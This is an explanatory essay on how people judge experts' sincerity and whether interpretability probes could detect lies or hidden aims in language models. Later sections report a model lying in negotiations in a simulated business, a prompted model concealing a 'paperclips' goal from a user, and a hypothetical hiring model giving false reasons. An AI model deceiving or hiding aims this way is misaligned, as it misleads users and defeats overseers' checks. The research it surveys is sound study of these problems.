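# Can inspecting an AI model's internals reveal motives that a human expert could keep hidden?

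## How do we judge an expert's motives without sharing the expertise?

People rely on experts for knowledge they lack, and that lack also makes it hard for them to check what an expert says. Patients depend on doctors in this way, and jurors depend on forensic witnesses. Philosophers of testimony, who study how people learn from what others tell them, ask when such dependence is reasonable. The answer depends partly on the expert's competence and partly on the expert's motives. A motive is an aim or interest that shapes what someone says. Sincerity is narrower and means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true.

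People now ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many questions they used to take to a professional. Someone who asks a model about a rash or a lease depends on it much as a patient depends on a doctor. Engineers can record the numbers a model computes on its way to an answer, compare them across answers, and change them, but nobody can inspect a doctor's thoughts this way. Researchers have used these recordings to build lie detectors for models and to search for aims that don't appear in a model's answers. How much these tools add depends on how well people can already decide whether to trust a human expert without seeing inside the expert's mind.

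### The novice–expert problem

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man could tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The modern form of the problem comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), in which a novice must decide which of two people to believe when both claim expertise and they contradict each other. The novice cannot judge their claims from his or her own knowledge of the subject, and Goldman rules out solving the problem by having the novice learn it. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses is in a similar position. The juror did not see the crime, but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Goldman asks whether a person who must choose between two oncologists has comparable evidence.

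John Hardwig called a layperson's reliance on an expert blind, because the layperson lacks the expert's reasons for the conclusion. Goldman agrees that the layperson usually lacks those reasons, but argues that a novice who may have no idea why a drug works can still have good grounds for thinking that one pharmacologist has better reasons than another. Tyler Burge and Richard Foley hold that people may accept what others tell them unless they have a reason to doubt it. That principle does not help when two experts disagree, because it allows the novice to believe each of them, and the novice cannot believe both.

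Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- The experts' arguments: a novice who cannot follow the evidence may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves objections standing.
- The agreement of other experts with one side or the other.
- Appraisals by people who know the field, including the degrees and licences that they confer.
- Evidence of the experts' interests and biases.
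- Track records: nobody without training can predict an eclipse, but anybody can check the prediction when the day comes.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence, when a novice can get them. But track records, like arguments, agreement and credentials, are mainly evidence of competence. Only evidence about interests and biases bears directly on motive. A mechanic who has repaired a hundred cars correctly has shown the ability to find a fault, but may still recommend an unnecessary repair when business is slow.

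### Interests and biases

Under Goldman's rule, if a novice has excellent evidence that one expert is biased, no evidence that a rival is, and no other basis for preferring either, the novice is justified in trusting the rival more.

An interest can make an expert's testimony unreliable in two ways. The expert may lie, or may sincerely hold an opinion that the interest has biased. Goldman mentions the witness whom defence lawyers hire repeatedly in the same type of lawsuit. Such a witness has an economic reason to testify strongly, because future work depends on how the testimony goes. One witness might say things they privately reject, while another might have come to believe every word. The two look alike to the jury, and their testimony is equally unreliable. An observer who could read their minds would find a belief that contradicts the testimony only in the liar, so a perfect lie detector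 would catch the liar but clear the sincere witness.

Goldman's evidence that interests bias experts' conclusions is a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which compared published reports on new cancer drugs by who had paid for them. It found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Goldman describes them only as research reports, but the article's title shows that they were economic analyses, which weigh a drug's cost against its benefits.

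A novice can use these figures to estimate roughly how much to discount company-sponsored reports by making two strong assumptions: that companies and nonprofits studied equally good drugs, and that the nonprofit verdicts were right. In that case, 38 of every 100 company-sponsored reports should have been unfavourable, but only 5 were, so at least 33 of the other 95, about a third, were too favourable. The first assumption is shakier, since a company may pay for an analysis only when it expects the drug to do well.

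Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, got round that difficulty for psychiatric drugs by comparing trials of the same pairs of drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. For example, ScienceBlog reported that the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, funded alone, but in only one of three trials with other funding. The trials were randomised and double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. Medicine relies on this design to prevent bias, but it did not prevent bias towards the sponsor's drug.

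Across larger bodies of research, the average difference between industry-sponsored studies and others is smaller. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers for the medical research network Cochrane, industry-sponsored studies reported efficacy results that favoured the sponsor's product 1.27 times as often as other studies did. Xie and Zhou (2022) found that analyses of what treatments cost for each additional year of healthy life gave a figure 33% lower where industry had paid. But the two groups overlap heavily. *Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis*, a critique that draws on the same data, reports that 78.7% of the industry-sponsored analyses put the cost below $50,000 per healthy year, compared with 65.4% of the rest. Someone who knows only that industry paid for an analysis therefore has a reason for caution but very little idea whether it is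 wrong.

These numbers link the source of funding to a pattern across many reports, but they don't measure anyone's state of mind. The pattern would appear if some researchers lied, but also if nobody lied and researchers decided every close call in their sponsors' favor, or if companies picked easy comparisons. Oostrom found that publication bias, the tendency for disappointing results to go unpublished, plays an important part. If that is the whole explanation, every author may be honest and accurate, and the motive that distorts the published record belongs to whoever decided which trials to release.

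Goldman considers a bias shared by a whole discipline more serious than any individual's financial interest, because a novice has more trouble seeing it. Researchers in a field that competes for funding may habitually overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. A field that has shut out people with certain points of view may fail to gather evidence those people would have looked for. In either case, a novice who asks a second expert from the same field encounters the same bias.

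Some arithmetic that Goldman sets out for a different purpose explains why the second opinion may then be worthless. Let H be a claim and X an expert who believes it. The force of X's opinion as evidence is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

P(X believes H, given that H is true) / P(X believes H, given that H is false)

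If X is twice as likely to believe H when it is true as when it is false, the ratio is 2, and a novice who learns X's opinion should double the odds on H. When a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies again, by this ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

Suppose Y is just as likely to side with X when H is false as when it is true. The second ratio is then 1, and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector" of X. Y might agree with X only 40% of the time and still fit this description, so long as the truth of H makes no difference to how often they agree. Goldman's example is a guru with disciples. Researchers who all depend on the same grants could behave in the same way without consulting one another, and then a hundred endorsements would provide no more evidence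 than the first. Friedberg and colleagues could detect a bias among company-sponsored reports because they had nonprofit reports to compare them with, but there is no such comparison group when everyone in a field shares a bias.

### When every expert has a reason to mislead

Under Goldman's rule, the novice should prefer the expert without the bias. In the 2016 book chapter *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero considers what happens when there is no such expert. He defines a "strategic expertise context" by four conditions. One party knows much less than the other, and both are aware of it; the gap comes from expertise; their interests do not fully coincide; and this mismatch gives the novice at least some reason to withhold complete trust. Examples include a doctor explaining why an operation went badly and a scientist asking for a grant. The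 expert in such a case may be honest, but the novice cannot rule out deception.

Guerrero argues that in these contexts a novice who accepts an expert's word without investigating it gains neither knowledge nor a justified belief. The argument about knowledge relies on a condition that many philosophers accept, that a person knows something only if they could not easily have been wrong about it. A novice who believes something true because an honest expert said it is right by luck, since the novice cannot tell honest experts from dishonest ones and would have believed a dishonest expert's falsehood just as readily.

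This conclusion is open to challenge. Guerrero concedes in a note that on some versions of the condition it may be enough that the expert is good, whether or not the novice can tell. He doubts this but does not argue the point in full. He also thinks that people may rely on testimony mostly in strategic contexts, but admits that nobody has good data on how common these contexts are. Neither issue affects his narrower point that a novice who knows an expert has something to gain should look for more than the expert's word.

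The signs a novice might look for are less useful for judging an expert's sincerity than her competence. Guerrero distinguishes whether someone is an expert from whether, on a given occasion, the expert "believes her testimony is the truest thing she is able to say". Diplomas and licences help establish expertise but are hardly any help in judging sincerity. Disclosure of interests, the standard remedy, often adds nothing new because people already know about the interest, as when a salesman wants to make a sale. Disclosures also usually leave out the wish for prestige or influence, which nearly every expert has to some degree.

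A record of integrity would be more useful. For Guerrero, this would include any evidence that an expert has faked data, quoted opponents out of context, withheld unfavorable results, or kept repeating a refuted claim without answering the refutation. The novice would need this as well as a record of success, and for most experts neither exists in a form that the public can find and understand. He proposes a public database of experts that would hold both records. Courts and journalists could draw names from it at random instead of choosing the expert who suits them. He grants that the database would work less well where all the experts in a field share a bias.

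We can sometimes change the expert's incentives too. Guerrero recalls the officials responsible for preparing China Southern Airlines' computers for the year 2000, who were flying on one of its planes when the new year began. A passenger on that flight had good reason for confidence without knowing anything about the officials' characters. But as Guerrero says, such an arrangement removes the need to trust someone's testimony without showing that the testimony is sincere.

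### How well people detect lies unaided

A novice might hope to learn more about a person by watching and listening. American courts rely on this, and instruct jurors to consider a witness's demeanour. Psychologists have tested the ability in hundreds of experiments. Typically, some participants make true and false statements, and other participants who don't know them judge on the spot whether each statement is true.

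*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports of experiments in which people judged whether others were lying, with 24,483 judges in total. It excluded experiments that gave the judges training or an instrument such as a polygraph or a brain scanner. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They accepted 61% of the true statements and caught 47% of the lies. People do have some ability to detect lies, and the effect is not small by the standards of social psychology, but it is far too weak to settle whether a particular person is lying.

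Experience does not seem to make people better at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found 20 direct comparisons between ordinary judges and people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, psychiatrists and auditors, and the professionals did no better. There is also no good evidence that a few people are exceptionally good at it. Science News' *Lie defectives* describes the same two psychologists' later analysis of individual scores. The best score was about 75%, no higher than the best that guessing would have produced.

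The few clues that someone is lying seem to be mostly in their words. Judges who saw only a picture, without sound, scored about 50.5%, barely above chance. Those who read a transcript told lies from truths better than that, and were not significantly worse than those who could hear the speaker. Appearances can also mislead judges. Speakers with a strong motive to be believed looked less honest on video whether or not they were lying, so an honest expert with a lot at stake may look dishonest. People also tend to suspect the wrong speakers. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports a strong correlation (0.59) between seeming incompetent and being judged a liar. If this also holds for experts, a fluent and well-prepared one will attract little suspicion, whether or not they are honest.

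The 54% figure may understate how well people detect lies in ordinary life, because the experimenters kept judges from knowing who had a motive to lie and gave them no time to make inquiries. Outside the laboratory, people use that sort of information. When researchers asked people how they had discovered a lie, few mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time; most had learned the truth from third parties or physical evidence, days or even months later. So if people do better in ordinary life, it is largely because they rely on circumstances rather than behaviour. The experiments also deal only with lies, so they don't measure how well people recognise experts whose interests have biased their judgement but who believe what they say.

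### Terms for inspecting a model

With a language model, researchers can also examine the computation that produces an answer. The model splits text into words or parts of words and passes them through a long series of layers of arithmetic. At each layer, every piece of text has its own list of numbers, often thousands of them, which the next layer uses to compute another list. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with every text, unlike the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training that ordinarily stay the same from one conversation to the next. A researcher can therefore have a model give a true answer and a false answer to the same question and compare the activations behind the two.

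Inspecting a model's internals requires white-box access. Nearly everyone who uses a commercial chatbot has only black-box access, which lets them enter text and read the output. A novice will therefore normally learn about a model's activations from another expert, and must then judge that expert too.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as whether an answer is a lie, from a model's activations. A reading is the result that a probe or similar method gives for a particular case.

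A detector can miss a lie or flag an honest answer, so we need two numbers to describe its performance. Recall is the share of lies it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest answers it wrongly flags. The people in Bond and DePaulo's analysis had a recall of 47% and a false positive rate of 39%. Accuracy alone would hide how often each error occurs. On an even mix of truths and lies, a judge who believed everybody would be right half the time without catching any lies.

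Unaided human judges catch 47% of lies and wrongly flag 39% of true statements. The ratio of these rates, about 1.2, is the likelihood ratio of an accusation, the factor by which it multiplies the odds that a statement is a lie. If one statement in ten is a lie, those odds start at 1 to 9, and an accusation raises the probability of a lie from 10% to about 12%. A detector that caught the same share of lies but wrongly flagged only 1% of true statements would have a likelihood ratio of 47 and raise the probability to about 84%.

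## Can instruments detect hidden motives in people?

People's behaviour reveals little about their sincerity, but an instrument that measures the body or the brain might reveal more. Police forces and security agencies have relied on the polygraph for decades, and neuroscientists have tried brain scanners since the early 2000s.

### The polygraph

While a person answers questions, a polygraph usually records their breathing, pulse, blood pressure and how well their skin conducts electricity, which changes with sweating. None of these measures lying directly. The examiner sees that the person reacted physically to a question and infers that they were afraid of being caught lying.

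People also get nervous for reasons other than lying. The psychologist William Moulton Marston, who developed a blood-pressure test for deception in 1915, thought he could tell the difference. *Frye v. United States* (1923), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on his test, describes the theory that nervousness about the examination raises blood pressure at the start and then wears off, while a liar's blood pressure keeps climbing as the questions approach what he is hiding.

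Eighty years later, researchers had still not properly tested theories of this kind. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence for the US Department of Energy, concluded that people telling the truth can also feel the fear and anxiety that often accompany lying. It found some evidence that honest people react like liars when others believe they are guilty, or when they belong to a stigmatised group. Liars can also deliberately alter everything the polygraph measures.

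Examiners try to allow for nervousness by comparing a person's reactions to different questions. In a comparison-question test, they mix questions about the crime ("Did you take the money from the safe?") with vaguer ones about ordinary misconduct ("Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?"). Most people have done something like this, so the examiner expects an innocent person to worry more about the vague question and a guilty person to worry more about the one about the safe. But an innocent person may also worry more about the safe question, because it could send them to prison.

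A concealed-information test checks whether a suspect recognizes details of a crime. The examiner might read out five sums of money, one of which is the amount stolen. Someone who doesn't know the amount has about a one in five chance of reacting most strongly to it. Over four such questions, the chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the right answer every time is 1 in 625. That figure holds only if the details haven't leaked and the wrong answers sound equally plausible. The test also detects knowledge, which an honest witness to the theft would have too. And the examiner must know the right answer beforehand, so the method is little help in discovering a motive that only the suspect knows.

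### Why most of the people flagged are innocent

The Council's panel estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies of specific incidents, typically mock crimes staged in a laboratory. It concluded that the polygraph could distinguish lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection" in people not trained to beat the test. The panel thought the studies almost certainly overestimated accuracy in real investigations. It expected accuracy to be lower still in security screening, where there is no particular incident to ask about. For example, an employee asked whether they have ever revealed classified information may not be sure what counts.

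To show what screening would involve, the panel imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It gave the polygraph an accuracy index of 0.90, which was more than it thought a real one could achieve. The index is the probability that a randomly chosen spy looks more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen loyal employee. The agency must still decide how strong a reaction counts as failing, and the panel worked out the results for two thresholds:

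| | Sensitive threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Spies as a share of those who fail | 0.5% | 4.9% |

At the sensitive threshold, the test flags 80% of the spies and 16% of the loyal employees, so a spy is 5 times as likely to fail as a loyal employee (a likelihood ratio of 5). But only 1 in 1,000 employees is a spy, so someone who fails has only about a 0.5% chance of being one. At the strict threshold the likelihood ratio rises to about 51, but the chance that someone who fails is a spy is still below 5%.

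This is the base-rate effect. The chance that someone who fails the test is lying depends on how common liars are in the group as well as on the test. If half of the 10,000 employees were spies, 83% of those who failed at the sensitive threshold would be guilty. Overall accuracy is especially misleading when only ten in 10,000 are spies, because the strict threshold then classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies.

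Doctors sometimes screen for rare diseases with imperfect tests, but they can follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The panel pointed out that no such follow-up exists for the polygraph, and advised that if agencies used it for screening at all, a failed test should only prompt further investigation. The panel still expected screening to deter some wrongdoing and produce some confessions, because people believe the polygraph works. Cumming (2007) told Congress in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* that the department had ended general polygraph screening in October 2006.

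### Brain scans

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in different parts of the brain. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) explain in *fMRI Lie Detection* that the method is appealing because it might detect the mental work of deception, whereas the polygraph detects only the emotion that may come with it.

In most of the experiments, volunteers lie because the researchers tell them to. In one early study they received two playing cards and denied having one of them. In another they picked a number between 3 and 8 and denied picking it. Andrew Kozel and colleagues had volunteers "steal" either a ring or a watch and deny taking both, so that one of the denials was a lie. The researchers then compared brain activity during the lies with activity during the true answers.

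Farah and colleagues pooled 23 studies of this type. Several brain regions, many towards the front, were more active during lies in more studies than chance would explain, but no region showed this pattern in nearly all the studies. Most studies reported only group averages, while those that tested individuals reported accuracies between 69% and 100%. Two analyses of one dataset classified single answers correctly 78% and 88% of the time, but participants in that experiment pressed the button for a true answer much less often than the one for a lie, and the scans may have reflected this difference.

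These figures mostly describe how well a scan separates a person's lies from the same person's true answers. Picking liars out of a group is harder. Kozel's team tried it with 25 people on whom their method had already worked once. Only some committed a mock crime, but all denied it. The scans identified every liar but also flagged 67% of the innocent people. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, only slightly better than the 1.2 for people judging without an instrument.

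The scans may have been measuring something other than lies. Another team had three volunteers pick a number and then look at a series of numbers without answering. When they saw the number they had picked, all three showed more activity in brain regions that other studies had linked to lying. Volunteers who had memorised a banknote and a playing card showed a similar effect when they saw those items again. An object that someone has chosen or memorised attracts attention and brings back memories, whether or not the person lies about it.

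Instructed lies also leave out much of what happens when people lie by choice. The volunteer doesn't decide whether to lie, and deceives only people who expect it. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022) object in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses* that the volunteer also runs no risk. Risk seems to matter. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow*, a mock-theft experiment from 2013, activity in two brain areas rose when volunteers lied if they believed a lie detector was on, but not if they thought it was off. People can also deceive by telling the truth if they expect the listener not to believe them, and an experiment that labels every true answer honest will misclassify these answers.

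In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) let people choose whether to lie and checked what their detector was responding to. Each of the 33 participants saw two ways to divide money with a partner, one better for the participant and one better for the partner. The participant sent a message, true or false, saying which would earn the partner more, and the partner then picked one without seeing the amounts. A classifier trained on the other participants' scans could tell a person's average scan while lying from their average scan while honest 78.8% of the time. For single messages, it scored 56.6% on a measure where chance is 50%.

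The researchers then ran a second game with the same payoffs, in which the message only said which option the sender preferred, so recommending the selfish option was no longer a lie. The classifier still distinguished selfish from generous choices 69.7% of the time, not significantly worse than it had done with lies, and it could not distinguish lies from selfish choices that involved no lie. Much of what it had learned was therefore common to selfish choices, with or without a lie. When the researchers retrained it to predict lies while performing at chance on the second game, some signal specific to deception remained, so the original failure doesn't show that lies have no distinct signal.

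A reliable sign of selfishness would help anyone trying to judge an expert's motives. Kim and Kim (2021), in *Neural Representation in mPFC Reveals Hidden Selfish Motivation in White Lies*, looked for one in brain scans. They asked 36 people which side of a screen had more dots. On some trials, a wrong answer would shorten an unpleasant noise for the participant, a stranger, or both. A lie that helps both people looks the same whether the motive is selfish or kind. Kim and Kim trained a classifier on scans from the trials where only one person could benefit, then applied it to the trials where both could. It classified 17 people's motives as selfish and 19 people's as altruistic.

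The two groups lied about equally often on the shared trials. The main behavioural evidence for the labels was that people whose activity in one brain region looked more selfish told the shared lies faster. That fits a selfish motive, but people may lie quickly for other reasons. Kim and Kim had no independent record of why anybody lied, so they could not tell how many of the 36 labels were right.

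### Lie detection in court

American courts faced the same difficulty a century ago. James Frye confessed to killing a Washington doctor and then withdrew the confession. Marston tested him in jail and concluded that the confession was false. The trial judge would not let the jury hear about the test, and in 1923 the appeals court agreed, because the test had not gained "general acceptance" among physiologists and psychologists. Many courts adopted that standard for all kinds of scientific evidence. The jury convicted Frye, but he never accepted responsibility, so no one can be certain whether Marston was right.

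*Frye's Backstory* (2014) recounts that the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore later suggested amplifying the blood-pressure signal so that jurors could watch it change. Marston refused because he thought only experts should interpret it, which would have left jurors to take his word for what the instrument showed. By 2014, 29 states excluded polygraph results altogether, 15 admitted them if both sides had agreed before the test, and New Mexico admitted them routinely.

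The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered brain-scan evidence in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012). Semrau, a psychologist, ran companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, and prosecutors accused him of billing for more expensive services than his doctors had recorded. He said he had acted in good faith, so the case depended partly on his motives. His lawyer approached Steven Laken, head of Cephos, a company that sold fMRI lie detection. Laken scanned Semrau twice in one day and reported that Semrau was "not deceptive" about the billing codes but was "being deceptive" about a second set of charges. Laken attributed the second result to fatigue and repeated that scan two weeks later, and Semrau passed.

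Laken had published accuracy rates of 86% to 97%, but under questioning he acknowledged that a later study found 71%, and that the method wrongly classified honest people as lying around 60% to 70% of the time. The court worried that so many false positives could justify retesting anyone until they passed. It also noted that nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory, and that Semrau, at 63, was older than anyone in Laken's studies. Laken conceded that the scans could not show whether any single answer was true, and that they measured what Semrau believed during the test, not what he had intended when he sent the bills. Someone who had since convinced himself that he meant well might therefore pass.

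Semrau risked nothing by taking the tests, because the prosecution did not know about them and his lawyers could have withheld a bad result. Laken's company held a patent that named him as the inventor of a version of the method, and the government argued that he had produced most of the research supporting it. The jury would have had to weigh Laken's interests as well as Semrau's. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the scans. *Off-Label Neuroimaging* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that courts have continued to reject such evidence. It notes that fMRI studies usually have fewer than thirty participants, that other researchers seldom replicate them, and that nobody has shown that fMRI lie detection works in real life.

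### What researchers can do with a model but not with a person

The Sixth Circuit observed that only Semrau knew whether he was lying. With a language model, researchers can know the answer because they can train the model to pursue a hidden aim. They can then ask colleagues who don't know the aim to look for it, and count how often a method finds it and how often it raises a false alarm. Kozel's mock crimes also gave people a known secret, but only by having them act out a part. Planted aims are artificial too, and may leave plainer traces than aims a model picks up by accident in ordinary training.

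Researchers can also record far more from a model than from a brain. Kim and Kim's scanner took one image every two seconds and divided the brain into cubes three millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. It measured blood oxygen, which lags behind the neurons' activity by several seconds. Researchers with white-box access to a model can save every activation at every layer, although the activations aren't labelled with what they represent.

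Given the same text and settings, a model computes the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers can therefore ask it a question a thousand times, changing one word or one incentive each time, and it won't tire or remember the earlier attempts. By contrast, the man in Laken's third scan had already answered questions on the same subject in the scanner.

Finally, researchers can test cause and effect more precisely in a model than in a brain. Brain scans show which activity accompanies a lie, and doctors can stimulate parts of a living brain, but only crudely. In a model, researchers can change a chosen set of activations partway through the computation, let the rest run as usual, and see whether a false answer becomes a true one. If it does, those activations affect the answer, but they might do so for reasons unrelated to deception, for example by making the model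 more cautious about everything.

Two problems with detecting lies in people also apply to models. The first is the base-rate effect, which applies to any detector. If a model lies in one answer in a thousand, a probe that performed like the polygraph at the panel's sensitive threshold would be wrong about 199 of every 200 answers it flagged. The second is that a probe trained on a model's true and false answers may respond to something other than lying that differs between them, such as the subject or the model's uncertainty, just as Lee's classifier responded to selfishness. Researchers can check for this as Lee and colleagues did, by running the probe on honest answers that resemble the lies in those other respects.

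## Does a model have beliefs and aims that it could hide?

People lie when they say something they believe is false, and they hide a motive when they keep quiet about an aim. A language model can lie only if it has something that works like a belief, and it can hide a motive only if it has something that works like an aim. If a model has nothing like beliefs, a probe that separates its true answers from its false ones must be responding to some difference other than whether the model believes them.

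### Lying, misleading, error and sincere bias

A speaker lies by saying something they believe is false to make the listener believe it. A speaker can also mislead with statements they believe are true, usually by leaving something out. A speaker who makes an error believes the false statement. A sincerely biased speaker believes it too, but an interest has shaped the belief, as with Goldman's hired witness who has come to believe their own testimony.

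Models sometimes behave in ways that seem to fit these definitions. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, report that the company's model Claude Opus 4.6 lied in negotiations to cut its costs when it had to run a simulated business for maximum profit. They also mention models that state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They attribute this to limited ability, so it looks like plain error.

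Marks and colleagues show what misleading would look like by starting Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with half a sentence about taking care not to reveal a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with "making paperclips" and wrote that it could keep the secret by sticking to general differences between AI systems. It then gave the user a friendly answer that did not mention paperclips. Marks and colleagues doubt that the model had this goal before they prompted it. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about dangerous AI, and the model probably took the idea from those stories.

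*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a hypothetical model that interviews job applicants and recommends whom to hire. The model might base its recommendations on race or gender but give other reasons. Suppose it ranks a woman below an equally good man. It is sincerely biased if it internally represents her as the weaker candidate, but it is lying if it represents the two as equals. The written recommendation could be the same in both cases.

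A model's sincerity also doesn't depend on whether its answer is correct. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the example of a model that answers questions about the weather from one station's reports. Suppose the station's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. A model that doesn't know about the fault and answers "no wind" is sincere but may be wrong. If the model knows about the fault and infers that it is windy, the same answer is insincere, even though anyone who checks it against the station's report will mark it correct.

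### Four conditions for a belief

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and they came to track the truth, at least some of the time, because doing so helped them reproduce. A model might likewise predict text better if it keeps track of which statements are true.

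Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for a model's beliefs in its activations, because offering it bets, as economists can do to find out what people believe, doesn't work. A model can't collect winnings and may not care about money. They set four conditions for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

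To test accuracy, an experimenter runs a probe on settled facts that the model almost certainly met in training, such as the capital of France, and counts how often the probe is right. A high score is not enough, because the probe may have learned to recognise some other property that goes along with truth in a list of settled facts, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested another team's probes on common facts. Accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

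Coherence means that the readings must be consistent with one another. If a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9, it should give "Paris is not in France" 0.1. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading. An experimenter can run this test without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should add up to 1. Coherence alone is also too weak, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could pass the test.

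Uniformity requires the same pattern of activations to mark truth in every subject. To test for it, an experimenter might train a probe on statements about cities and try it on statements about plants. This condition matters most to a novice, because a probe can help with a question nobody can check only if it works outside the subjects it was trained on. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and a colleague found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities could differ between affirmative and negated sentences.

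The condition of use requires the model to rely on the state when it produces an answer. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a model that recommends what to take out in the rain. The experimenter changes the activations that seem to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true so that they mark it as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, the state was probably guiding its answers. The test is harder to interpret when the model may have a hidden aim. An honest speaker and a deceiver both do better with true beliefs but act on them differently, so an experimenter who doesn't know the model's aim can't predict exactly how its answers should change.

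Herrmann and Levinstein accept that models may have no states that meet the conditions, and think talk of a model's beliefs would then be much less useful. A state that represents the world may also be something other than a belief. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that even minds that have beliefs have other kinds of representation too. For example, people can imagine or suppose that it is raining without believing it.

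### Reading beliefs, wants and intentions

A complete record of a model's beliefs would still leave out what it wants. Chalmers (2025) proposes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that researchers try to identify both, along with intentions and degrees of confidence. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes. Each combines a proposition, which can be true or false, with an attitude towards it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

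Chalmers argues that both the proposition a model represents and the model's attitude toward it matter. If a tool shows only that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition would still not show whether it is a belief or a goal. A model that represents a certain group as often being refused loans may have learned a fact about banks, or it may have that outcome as a goal.

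The ideal tool would be what Chalmers calls a thought log, a running list of a model's most important attitudes. For a model playing chess, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. In 1974 the philosopher David Lewis imagined the similar task of working out what a man named Karl believes and desires from every physical fact about him. Lewis didn't consider this a real-life task, because nobody has that much information about a person, but researchers can have nearly that much about a model.

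Researchers lack a complete theory for inferring a model's beliefs and aims from information about its internals. Most theories identify what a state represents by what normally causes it, what it causes, or both. If pictures of cats activate a pattern, and strengthening the pattern makes the model write about cats, the pattern probably represents cats. Causes are less helpful for abstract concepts such as democracy, and effects often fit several interpretations. Many philosophers also hold that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, which activations alone don't reveal.

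Chalmers also found gaps in the tools available in early 2025:

- To train a probe, researchers need examples whose truth they know. They have these for a board game, where they can see every square, but seldom for realistic questions. A standard probe also tests for one proposition at a time, so it can't turn up an aim that nobody thought to look for.
- Probes for belief don't obviously extend to goals, because researchers would first need independent information about the model's goals. Planting an aim in a test model is one way to get it.
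- A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, can find things nobody specified in advance. One built for the model Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, of which about 100 were active at a time. Just under half seemed interpretable, but most of these corresponded to concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and not to whole propositions.
- Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text contains whole propositions and sometimes states a goal, but it often misrepresents the computation behind the answer and leaves things out.

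Chalmers expects thought logging to take decades and warns that a sophisticated AI system could find many ways to evade it. But thought logging doesn't require machines to have minds. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70, and goals in this simple sense are often enough to explain and predict what a system does.

### The objection that a model only plays characters

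It isn't obvious whose thoughts a log of a model's activations would record. *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes describing chatbots as playing characters, including when they appear to deceive. In an example from that paper, recounted in *Mask or Mind?* (Berger and Dung, 2026), a chatbot is instructed to sell cars for more than they are worth, although the model's weights encode the true values. The chatbot behaves like a dishonest salesman. On the role-play view, the dishonest intention belongs to the salesman character, just as the Joker's malice belongs to the Joker and not to the actor. The actor also has beliefs and aims offstage, but Shanahan and colleagues hold that for a model it is "role play all the way down".

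Marks and colleagues explain how a model could come to work like this. Developers first train it to predict all kinds of text. To continue a story or an argument well, the model must represent what the people in it believe and want. Developers then train the model on conversations in which a character called the Assistant gives helpful answers, and users mostly talk to that character. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and goals, but they are more cautious about attributing beliefs and goals to the model that produces the Assistant.

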